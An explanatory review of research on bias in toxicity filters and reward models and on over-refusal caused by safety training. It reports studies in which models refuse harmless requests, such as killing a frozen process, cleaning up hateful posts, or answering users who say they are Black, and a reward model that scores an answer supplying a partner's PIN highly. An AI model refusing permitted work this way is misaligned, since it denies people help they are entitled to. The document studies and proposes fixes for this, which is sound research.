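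Many of the generations that were still flagged contained identity terms. In the unfiltered model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all generations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the generations above 0.5. The share of generations above 0.5 containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One member of the team checked 50 flagged continuations and found about a third harmless, a third toxic and the rest unclear. A developer who kept trying to reduce the score could easily do so by getting the model to stop mentioning gay people.

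The score also showed a dialect gap that the raters didn't see. When the filtered model continued tweets, the probability of toxicity was 0.22 for AAE prompts and 0.14 for WAE prompts. The average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for WAE, a difference smaller than their standard errors.

### How much bias a small loss gap can hide

Welbl's team used loss to detect bias, but they also proved that loss can miss it almost completely. Their proof concerns an output filter that accepts every unflagged text and accepts a flagged one with a small probability ε. Whenever the filter rejects a text, the model draws again. If the model originally produced text x with probability p(x), the filtered system produces it with probability

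p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where c(x) is the chance of accepting x, and Z is the average chance of accepting a text. Since c(x) is never below ε and Z is never above 1, p′(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives a limit on the loss per token:

loss after filtering ≤ loss before filtering + (−ln ε) / n

For ε = 0.01 and a text of 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 4.605/100, or 0.046. That is less than a 5% increase in perplexity, although the filter rejects 99% of the texts it flags. If it flagged every text about women, the system would hardly ever write about women, yet the loss on those texts would barely change. This is because the filter reduces the probability of a whole document once, and the loss averages that reduction over every token. Even with ε at one in a hundred million, the loss can rise by at most 0.18.

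Unlike filtering, steering can lower the probability of the actual next word at every position, which is why perplexity rose sharply under GeDi. Xu et al. left their output filter out of the perplexity test because it doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, but crowd workers still found that the filtered text strayed from the topic more often on AAE prompts.

Filtering training data can also bias a model while changing its loss only slightly. If a model reproduced its training data perfectly, training it on filtered documents would give the same result as filtering its outputs, including the small change in loss. Real models learn imperfectly, and the filtered models did show measurable loss gaps, so a large gap is evidence of bias. To detect bias when the gap is small, researchers have to look at what a model writes, for example by counting how often it mentions a group.

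### What filters remove from web text now

These two 2021 experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and could only continue text. The strictest filter also deleted 78% of the corpus, whereas recent developers who publish figures report removing 5% to 8%. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined more realistic filters in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release their filtering code and that recent reports describe it only vaguely.

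They then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed. They used Wikidata, a public database, to sort these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
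|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective (above 0.8) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Most of the harm filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study lowered women's share of the mentions in the corpus, but only by a tiny amount. The share was 21.5% before filtering, 21.4% after the Dolma classifier and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list. They nevertheless conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible. The last two filters in the table, which select for quality rather than safety, raised women's share by much more than the harm filters lowered it. Filtering for similarity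 to OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, raised it to 24.7%.

The harm filters also removed some text as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The study provides little evidence about how the filters treat dialect or ordinary mentions of a group, because it counted only named people with entries in Wikidata. It also trained no models, so it can't show what a language model would lose.

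Filtering toxic text can reduce some kinds of bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly lowered the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the loss of data alone doesn't explain the full reduction in bias. Welbl's experiment lacked this kind of control. However, the BabyLM experiment measured bias and not coverage, which is how well a model handles text by and about a group, so a filtered model could repeat fewer stereotypes about Black Americans and still be worse at AAE.

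### Dialect in reward models

Developers now often train with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and score helpfulness as well as harm. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE with a rule-based program, then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

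Some of the errors would weaken safety training, and others would encourage over-refusal. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave a higher score to a refusal if the exchange was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN if it was in AAE. When someone asked where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model gave a higher score to a sympathetic reply in the mainstream English exchange, but to a refusal in the AAE one.

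All 17 models scored mainstream answers higher than their AAE translations, even when the prompt was in AAE. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. This may not always be harmful, since Mire's team cites a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The preference may also partly reflect clumsy translation. AAE speakers rated the program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

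*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found similarly unstable preferences in ten newer reward models. Yang gave each model the same reasoning problem in standard English and in AAE, followed by the same answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English for algorithm problems and to AAE for logic and planning.

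These differences matter less for training than they might seem to, because reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt. Faal's team, for example, subtracted the reward for the model's most likely continuation from the reward for each sampled one. If a reward model takes the same amount off every answer to an AAE prompt, the subtraction cancels that penalty. A bias passes into the language model when it changes which answer scores higher, and Mire's experiments test this more directly.

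### Repairing the labels and the classifier

If a classifier's bias causes the damage, the obvious remedy is a better classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several ways to build one from about 86,000 labelled tweets.

One method trains two models together, one on only an estimate of each tweet's dialect and the other on the full text. The first model learns the link between dialect and toxicity, which weakens the training signal for the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first model. Another method trains only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier, on the assumption that the easy ones can be classified from superficial cues.

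The team also tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into WAE, and if a tweet was labeled toxic but the classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged AAE tweets, and how often it flagged tweets from a separate collection by users who had stated their race.

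| Training method | False positives on AAE | Black authors flagged | White authors flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Two models | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| New labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Relabelling worked best, but it removed only about a third of the gap between authors. It also relied on GPT-3 to preserve the meaning of each tweet and on the original classifier to judge the translation. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them. The researchers offered the method only as a demonstration and recommended having AAE speakers label the data.

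Debiasing can also shift a classifier's errors from some texts to others. A version of the two-model method aimed at swear words cut the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%. The rate on tweets with identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, although three training runs are too few to be sure of that increase. The classifier's overall accuracy also fell. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports a related problem with adversarial training, which penalizes a classifier for encoding dialect. The debiased classifier flagged some harmless tweets that the original had passed, including tweets in AAE.

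These problems remain unsolved. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists misclassified dialect and reclaimed words among its central ethical concerns. None of the experiments on classifier repair included training a language model with the repaired classifier, so they don't show whether the repair reduces bias in the model.

### Repairing the reward or the steering

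Faal's team trained a language model with a classifier designed to be fairer. Their reward model learned two tasks together: detecting toxicity and recognizing which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned. They hoped this would help it distinguish a mention of a group from an attack on one. It found 90% of the toxic comments, compared with 71% for a classifier trained on toxicity alone, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%.

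They used it to train the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.234 to 0.005. They also measured perplexity on prompts about different groups and compared the result with that of ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic text.

| Prompts about | Original GPT-2 | Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
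| Women | 71.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Men | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| African Americans | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 83.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| Latino Americans | 81.1 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 71.2 | 77.3 | 95.1 |

Perplexity fell for every racial minority group, which is encouraging, but it rose by 9% for women, 4% for men and 34% for religion. The perplexities appear to have been measured on the models' own continuations. If so, a low value means the text is predictable, and a model could achieve it by writing bland sentences about Latino Americans without getting any better at understanding text by or about them.

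The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repaired reward either. Faal's team changed the training method and the classifier together, and they didn't train a second model with the toxicity-only classifier as its reward. So the improvement over fine-tuning could have come from reinforcement learning, or from the penalty for drifting from the original model. They also didn't test AAE or check whether the new classifier made fewer mistakes on harmless comments about a group.

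Another approach leaves the classifier alone and adds fairness as a second goal. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, introduced a steering method called UDDIA. It tries to reduce the mutual information between the next token x and an attribute a, such as gender:

I(x; a) = Σ p(x) p(a | x) log [p(a | x) / p(a)]

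The sum runs over all tokens and all values of the attribute. It is zero when a word is no more associated with women than with men. For toxicity, the method sets the target probability p(toxic) close to zero, which pushes the model towards harmless words. UDDIA makes these changes by adjusting a small part of the model's parameters during generation. If the resulting text isn't fluent enough, UDDIA starts again and adjusts fewer layers.

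The team tested UDDIA on GPT-2 Large with 175 prompts that mentioned a man or a woman, plus a gender-swapped copy of each. The method reduced the probability of toxicity from 71.4% to 10.0%. It also reduced the perplexity gap between the genders from 5.5 to 3.1, whereas PPLM widened it to 10.5.

However, a version of UDDIA that only reduced toxicity had an even smaller perplexity gap of 2.8, so the fairness goal can't explain the improvement over PPLM. A better classifier can't explain it either, because UDDIA used PPLM's toxicity classifier unchanged. The most likely explanation is that UDDIA intervenes more gently. The fairness goal did help in other ways, for example by making toxicity more similar for the two genders. The experiment covered only gender and measured the fluency of generated text, so it doesn't show whether gentler steering would also preserve AAE.

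No published experiment appears to have shown that repairing the classifier alone restores a language model's coverage of the affected groups and dialects. To test this, researchers would have to filter the same corpus with the original and repaired classifiers, remove the same amount of text each time, and train otherwise identical models on the results. They would also need a third model, trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, to measure how much of the damage came from losing data. They would then compare the models' loss on AAE and on text about each group, how often each model writes about those groups, and how well it continues an AAE prompt. Zhou's results suggest that current repairs would restore only part of the lost coverage. Even a complete repair would leave the gap that GPT-2 had before detoxification.

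## Shortcuts the model learns even when the labels are correct

Even if a developer fixed every label and classifier, the model could still refuse harmless requests. Suppose a safety dataset correctly pairs 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 questions about cooking and travel with helpful answers. If every harmful prompt contains a word such as "kill" or "bomb" and none of the harmless questions do, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever such a word appears. It may then refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process, because no training example used such a word in a harmless request.

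Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on an easy cue that fits its training examples instead of the distinction it was meant to learn. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace such cues to the way people put datasets together. Examples of a task also have incidental properties, and fine-tuning can't separate them from the task. They cite a 2020 paper by Geirhos and others on how shortcuts make models fail on inputs unlike their training data.

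The link between "kill" and refusal is the same kind of correlation as the one between "gay" and toxicity in Jigsaw's comments. But the language model learns this one directly from its safety examples, so it can arise without a biased classifier or mislabelled text. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, "Did they really shitcan the entire project" after so much effort. The model replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the cancellation, and objected to the word "shitcan".

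### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A model that could learn either the word or the intent tends to learn the word because it is simpler, a tendency called simplicity bias. This can lead to gradient starvation, where the easy cue reduces the loss so far that too little training signal remains for the model to learn anything harder. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to safety training in *DeShortcut-Align*, crediting them to Shah and others (2020) and Pezeshki and others (2021).

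Suppose a model must choose between refusing and answering, and it initially gives the correct refusal a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69, and the strength of the training signal is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The model then learns that a sensitive word predicts refusal, which raises the probability to 0.99. The loss and the signal both fall to about 0.01, so any feature that could help the model recognize intent now receives a fiftieth of the signal it had at the start.

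The easy cue gets ahead because it looks much the same in every example, so the updates that strengthen it add up. Harmful intent takes many forms, and the updates for it partly cancel each other out. Liu's team illustrates this with a simple linear model, in which C is the intent of the prompt, S is the easy cue, and the two θs are the weights that the model learns:

prediction = θ_C × C + θ_S × S

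If e is the error signal, the gradient is e × C for the first weight, θ_C, and e × S for the second. Once the cue alone predicts the refusal, e approaches zero and both weights stop changing, even if θ_C has barely moved. According to Liu and colleagues, this is less of a problem in mathematics, where the right answers vary too much for a simple cue to predict them. A simple cue can predict refusals because they are nearly all alike.

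The same stall can occur in reinforcement learning. Liu's team used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (four here) and learns from how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. If all four answers are refusals that earn the full reward of 1, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

Liu and colleagues present their linear model as an intuition rather than a proof. In the model, the easy cue hardly varies between prompts. That fits formatting, which accompanies every prompt, better than sensitive words, which appear only in some.

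### Over-refusal during safety training

Liu and colleagues tracked a model during reinforcement learning and divided the process into three phases. As one measure, they compared how often the model responded safely to harmful prompts with and without the markers that chat software uses to show where the user's text ends and the model's answer begins. They treated the difference as a sign of how much the model's refusals depended on formatting.

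- **Up to step 40:** The reward, over-refusal and the formatting gap all rose. The model appeared to be linking the markers themselves to refusal.
- **Steps 40 to 100:** The formatting gap narrowed and the reward was already close to its maximum, but over-refusal kept rising. The team's interpretation is that the model had begun to rely on sensitive words.
- **After step 100:** The reward levelled off near 1, and the part of the loss that drives learning shrank sharply. This is the phase that they describe as gradient starvation.

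The curves fit this account but don't establish all of it. None of them measures reliance on particular words, so the second phase is an inference from over-refusal rising while the formatting gap fell. The size of the loss is also an indirect measure of learning in GRPO, because the normalized rewards in each group sum to zero even when the update is large. The fact that the reward levelled off is better evidence that the signal had faded.

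The finished models provide clearer evidence that safety training caused the over-refusal, because Liu's team also tested each model before training. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.7% of harmless prompts and responded safely to 46.4% of harmful ones. Afterward, it refused 74.3% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 99.9% of the harmful ones. Over-refusal rose from 3.0% to 42.3% in a 14-billion-parameter version and from 12.3% to 34.0% in Qwen3-4B. These increases are displaced harm in the strict sense, though the rates would be much lower in ordinary use because the harmless prompts came from three tests designed to provoke refusals.

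To test whether the 7B model was reacting to words, the team generated a harmless counterpart to each of 150 harmful prompts, keeping the prompt's most sensitive words. The trained model responded safely to 148 of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 142 of the harmless ones. It still solved 91.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But prompts that share sensitive words usually share a topic too, so the model may have been reacting to topics such as hacking rather than to individual words.

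The experiment is also an extreme case. Liu and colleagues describe adding harmless prompts to the training data only as part of their proposed fix, so refusing was probably always correct in the ordinary training they compared it with. Such training does little to teach a model when not to refuse.

### Why harmless training examples don't fully prevent over-refusal

Chen and colleagues studied training data that did include such prompts. Of their 500 examples, 200 were harmful prompts with refusals. The other 300 had helpful answers, 200 to everyday prompts and 100 to borderline prompts, which look harmful but aren't. They tested the models on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of borderline prompts that had supplied 50 of the training examples. Fine-tuning cut refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat from 73.5% to 34.0%. But refusals by Google's Gemma-7B-it rose from 37.8% to 41.9%, although they fell on three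 of the four other tests.

The team looked for an explanation in the gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. The gradients for different harmful prompts were similar. They also resembled the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt more than the gradient for answering it, so learning to refuse harmful prompts could also teach the model to refuse borderline ones.

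The harmful prompts' gradients were concentrated in a few directions. To measure this, Chen's team used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of gradients. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the share captured by the top k directions is:

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top ten directions captured 78% of the gradients for harmful prompts with refusals, but only 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Chen and colleagues call the space spanned by these directions the refusal subspace. It is "low-rank", meaning it has far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters.

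Refusals tend to use the same phrases, which could produce this concentration even if the prompts contributed nothing. To test this, the team paired the harmless prompts with the same refusals, and the share rose from 29% to 57%. The wording of refusals therefore explains much of the concentration, but not the gap between 57% and 78%. Chen and colleagues attribute that gap to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals. It could also exist because the harmful prompts were more alike than the harmless ones, which the experiment didn't control for.

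### How a harmful example changes the answer to a harmless one

The paper's Proposition 1 describes how a training step on harmful prompts affects a borderline one. It defines the preference for refusal as

m = ln p(refusal) − ln p(helpful answer)

and considers a small step of size h on the harmful examples. To a first approximation, the preference changes by

change in m ≈ h × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

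g_harm is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the borderline prompt. The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Chen's team splits this product into A, the part inside the refusal subspace, and R, the part outside it. According to the proposition, if A is greater than the absolute value of R, a small enough step increases the model's tendency to refuse the borderline prompt.

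A model with only two parameters makes this easier to follow. Let g_harm be (1, 0), g_refuse (0.6, 0.2) and g_help (0.2, 0.7). A step on the harmful examples reduces the loss for the refusal by 0.6h and the loss for the helpful answer by 0.2h. Both responses become more likely, but the refusal gains more:

h × [(0.6 − 0.2) × 1 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 0] = 0.4h

If the refusal subspace is the first axis, A is 0.4 and R is 0, so the condition holds.

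Training on the correct answer to the borderline prompt works in the opposite direction. A step of the same size along g_help changes the preference by

h × [(0.6 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 0.7] = −0.27h

After one training step on a harmful prompt and one on a borderline prompt, the model is still 0.13h more inclined to refuse, although both examples were labeled correctly. Chen's training data contained two harmful prompts for every borderline one, which would make the imbalance larger.

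The proposition follows from calculus, but how often its condition holds and how much it matters still need to be tested. In three models, the condition held for 70% to 84% of borderline prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. However, the formula's predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual changes after a step (0.24 to 0.37).

The helpful examples also had more influence than the calculation might suggest, and on average they outweighed the harmful ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average preference for refusal on unseen borderline prompts fell from 0.215 to −0.093 during ordinary fine-tuning. A negative value means that the model found the helpful answer more likely.

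Another of the team's experiments suggests that the effect explains some refusals better than others. When they halved the weight of the harmful examples, refusals fell from 7.7% to 3.3% on the OKTest benchmark, but only from 34.0% to 31.4% on OR-Bench-Hard. If the harmful gradients were the main cause of the OR-Bench-Hard refusals, halving their weight should probably have helped more. The change also reduced the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response from 97.9% to 87.8%.

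The way the model represents the prompts may be part of the remaining explanation. Chen and colleagues plotted the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that harmful and borderline prompts formed distinct groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The model may therefore detect a difference that it does not use when generating a response. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can show an overlap between groups that are separate in other dimensions.

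### Which groups and users bear the cost

If models react to surface cues, over-refusal should be more common for prompts that name certain groups. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested this by asking nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful and offensive posts while keeping their meaning, a harmless request that a moderator might make. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include answers that completed the task but added moral advice.

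Im's team divided each target type's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. If 10% of all posts concerned nationality, for example, 16.3% of the refused posts did. Race and sexual orientation were also over-represented, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.30, while gender and sex had a ratio of 0.81. A model with this pattern gives people less help with cleaning up abuse aimed at immigrants or Muslims than with cleaning up sexist abuse.

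These ratios don't prove that the models reacted to the groups themselves, because the refused posts were also more toxic than average in nearly every comparison. If posts about nationality are more toxic than posts about gender, nationality would be over-represented among refusals even if the model ignored the target. Another language model, Phi-4, labelled both the refusals and the targets, and its refusal labels agreed only moderately well with human annotators' labels (kappa of about 0.7). Swapping the group named in otherwise identical posts would be a better test.

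Wording seems to affect the refusals, but swear words alone can't explain them, since only about 20% of the refused posts in one dataset contained any, and 50% to 60% in the other two. When Im and colleagues had English posts translated into Chinese before asking GPT-4o mini to clean them up, its refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The task was the same, but the translation may have softened some posts, and the model may be worse at recognizing hate in Chinese.

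Over-refusal can also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard American English.

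Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When users stated no identity, its refusal rates for African American English (AAE) and standard English differed by only 0.6 points. Toxicity classifiers often react to AAE itself, but Gemma's refusals depended much more on the stated identity. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has made models sensitive to explicit identity words.

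The 7.5-point gap is good evidence of a reaction to the word "Black", because the introductions were otherwise identical. It is weaker evidence about safety training. Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Since the prompts were unfinished sentences, asking for the rest could reflect confusion rather than caution. Even so, a user who said he was Black more often had to make an extra effort to get an answer.

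The dialect comparison is less controlled because it changed the whole instruction rather than one word. It also represented each dialect with a single sentence, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model.

Answers to the dialect prompts were more negative about the people and topics they described. Haq and Saldías see this as a loss of protection, but the difference was small. On a 0-to-1 measure of negative attitudes, answers scored 0.005 lower than those for white users when the user said he was Black, and 0.006 higher when he wrote in AAE. The less guarded answers could also be more informative. When asked about a former US congressman, the models mentioned "legal trouble" to some users who had stated their identity, but mentioned his conviction and time in prison when the instruction was in dialect.

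Neither study compared a model before and after safety training, so they show which groups over-refusal harms but not that the training caused the differences between groups.

### Adding harmless prompts with the same sensitive words

The most direct way to fix a shortcut is to add training examples where it gives the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues hid each token of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the model's probability of refusing. They selected up to 15 of the most influential tokens and asked a language model to write a harmless prompt that used them. For example, a request for help with insider trading became an academic question about how markets work. During training, the model received a high reward for answering the harmless prompt helpfully and a low one for refusing it.

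These contrastive examples also preserve the training signal. If half of the prompts with a sensitive word are harmless, a model that refuses all such prompts is wrong half the time, so its average reward can't reach the maximum. In Liu's experiment, the reward kept varying between about 0.85 and 0.95, and the part of the loss that drives learning remained much larger than in ordinary training.

They combined this with consistency training, aimed at formatting. The model processes each example once normally and once with the formatting markers hidden, and training encourages it to give the same safe response both times. The table shows each method's effect on the 7B model.

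| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Formatting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 46.4% | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 |
| With contrastive prompts | 28.7% | 98.4% | 12.9 |
| With consistency training | 70.0% | 99.3% | 2.6 |
| With both | 31.0% | 97.1% | 3.6 |

The contrastive prompts accounted for almost all of the reduction in over-refusal. But used alone, they nearly doubled the formatting gap, which suggests that a model that loses one shortcut can rely more on another. Consistency training closed most of that gap and hardly affected over-refusal, though a developer who cared only about over-refusal would do slightly better with the contrastive prompts alone.

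With both methods, the model still refused 31.0% of harmless prompts, so the methods removed about 60% of the over-refusal that safety training had added. The share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts rose from 0.1% to 2.9%, a small absolute increase but a large relative one. The trade-off was worse when Liu's team used contrastive prompts in supervised fine-tuning. Over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 28.0%, but safe responses also fell, from 90.2% to 85.9%.

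In the test with 150 pairs of prompts, the two methods together reduced refusals of the harmless versions from 142 to 49, while the model still responded safely to 147 of the harmful ones. This is the most favourable test for the methods, because the same procedure produced the harmless prompts for training and testing. The improvement from 74.3% to 31.0% is better evidence that they generalize, because those prompts came from independent benchmarks.

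Identifying the right words seems to matter less than having harmless examples at all. Choosing the words at random in supervised fine-tuning still reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, about two thirds of the reduction achieved with the most influential words. However, random choice reduced safety more, lowering safe responses to 80.2%.

A developer could also write contrastive prompts for the kinds of harmless requests that models refuse most often, such as those that mention a nationality or a religion. Liu's team reported refusal rates for whole benchmarks, not for each kind of request, so it isn't clear whether their prompts already help with these.

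### Removing the shared direction from the gradient

Chen and colleagues leave the training data as it is and change the gradient update. Their method, GOAL, takes the gradient for the correct answer to a borderline prompt and removes the part that lies in the refusal subspace. GOAL doesn't change the gradients for harmful prompts, so the model still learns to refuse them.

In the two-parameter example, GOAL changes g_help from (0.2, 0.7) to (0, 0.7). A step on the borderline prompt now reduces the preference for refusal by 0.35h, compared with 0.27h before. The part that GOAL removes made the helpful answer more likely, but it increased the likelihood of the refusal even more. The harmful examples still add 0.4h to the preference for refusal, so after one step of each kind, the model is 0.05h more inclined to refuse, instead of 0.13h.

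GOAL also trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts the model refused, and the second is the share of 516 harmful prompts it responded to safely.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient projection only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 37.8% / 97.5% | 41.9% / 97.7% | 34.0% / 98.5% | 29.9% / 98.8% |
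| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 73.5% / 99.8% | 34.0% / 97.9% | 28.1% / 98.1% | 23.0% / 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 80.0% / 99.8% | 41.0% / 99.8% | 30.0% / 98.8% | 27.0% / 99.8% |

Full GOAL reduced refusals in all three models and left them at least as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did. On 200 borderline prompts, human raters counted 21.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses as refusals after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0% after GOAL. The share of useful answers rose from 66.5% to 76.0%.

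The projection contributed less than the OR-Bench-Hard results suggest. Across all five over-refusal tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered an average of 85.5% of prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 87.4% with projection alone and 90.9% with full GOAL. Most of this model's improvement over its score before fine-tuning came from the 100 correctly answered borderline prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning also used. Good examples therefore seem to matter more than how the update handles them, at least in these models from 2023 and 2024.

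GOAL requires the developer to know which behaviour is spreading too far. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a related method, GRASP, for when nobody has identified the shortcut. It fine-tunes a model once, finds the strongest direction in the resulting weight changes, and then repeats the training from the start with that direction removed from every gradient. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit also shifted the model's answers to unrelated political questions to the right. GRASP reduced this shift by more than half, and the financial advice improved.

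Gilligan-Lee's team didn't test the method on over-refusal, where it could easily go wrong. The method assumes that the strongest direction represents the unwanted property, but in safety training the strongest direction may well be refusal itself. Removing it would then stop the model from learning to refuse harmful requests.

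## Explicit bias suppressed while implicit bias persists

Safety training can change a model's answers about a group without changing what the model associates with that group. Explicit bias is the bias a model shows when asked directly about a group. Implicit bias appears in indirect tasks, such as pairing words or judging a speaker from a sample of text. If every safety example openly mentions a group, the examples don't penalize the association itself, and a model can fit them by learning to recognize questions that mention a group and answer them carefully, much as it can learn to refuse whenever it sees a sensitive word.

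A simple formula shows what can happen next:

P(stereotyped answer) = (1 − r) × a

Here r is the probability that the model recognizes a question as being about a group and answers carefully, and a is the probability of a stereotyped answer when it doesn't. Suppose a is 0.8 and r starts at 0.2 for all questions, so 64% of answers are stereotyped. Training then raises r to 0.95 for direct questions, which lowers their rate to 4%. If r stays at 0.2 for indirect tasks, their rate stays at 64%, and training has failed to reduce this harm but hasn't caused it. If r falls to zero for indirect tasks, their rate rises to 80%, and only the 16-point increase is displaced harm.

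### Word vectors and toxic features

Researchers first documented the pattern in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. A common measure of a word's gender bias multiplied its vector w by the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Developers then adjusted the vectors until words such as "nurse" scored close to zero for gender bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two sets of vectors debiased this way. An algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy in one set and 85.6% in the other, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

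Some of the 1,000 words, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", have related meanings, so even perfect debiasing would leave some clusters. But professions kept their gendered neighbours too. The correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-associated neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 in one set and from 0.82 to 0.79 in the other.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar inside a language model. They trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

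To see what had changed, the team looked at the model's feed-forward layers, which add a weighted sum of stored vectors to the activations x:

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

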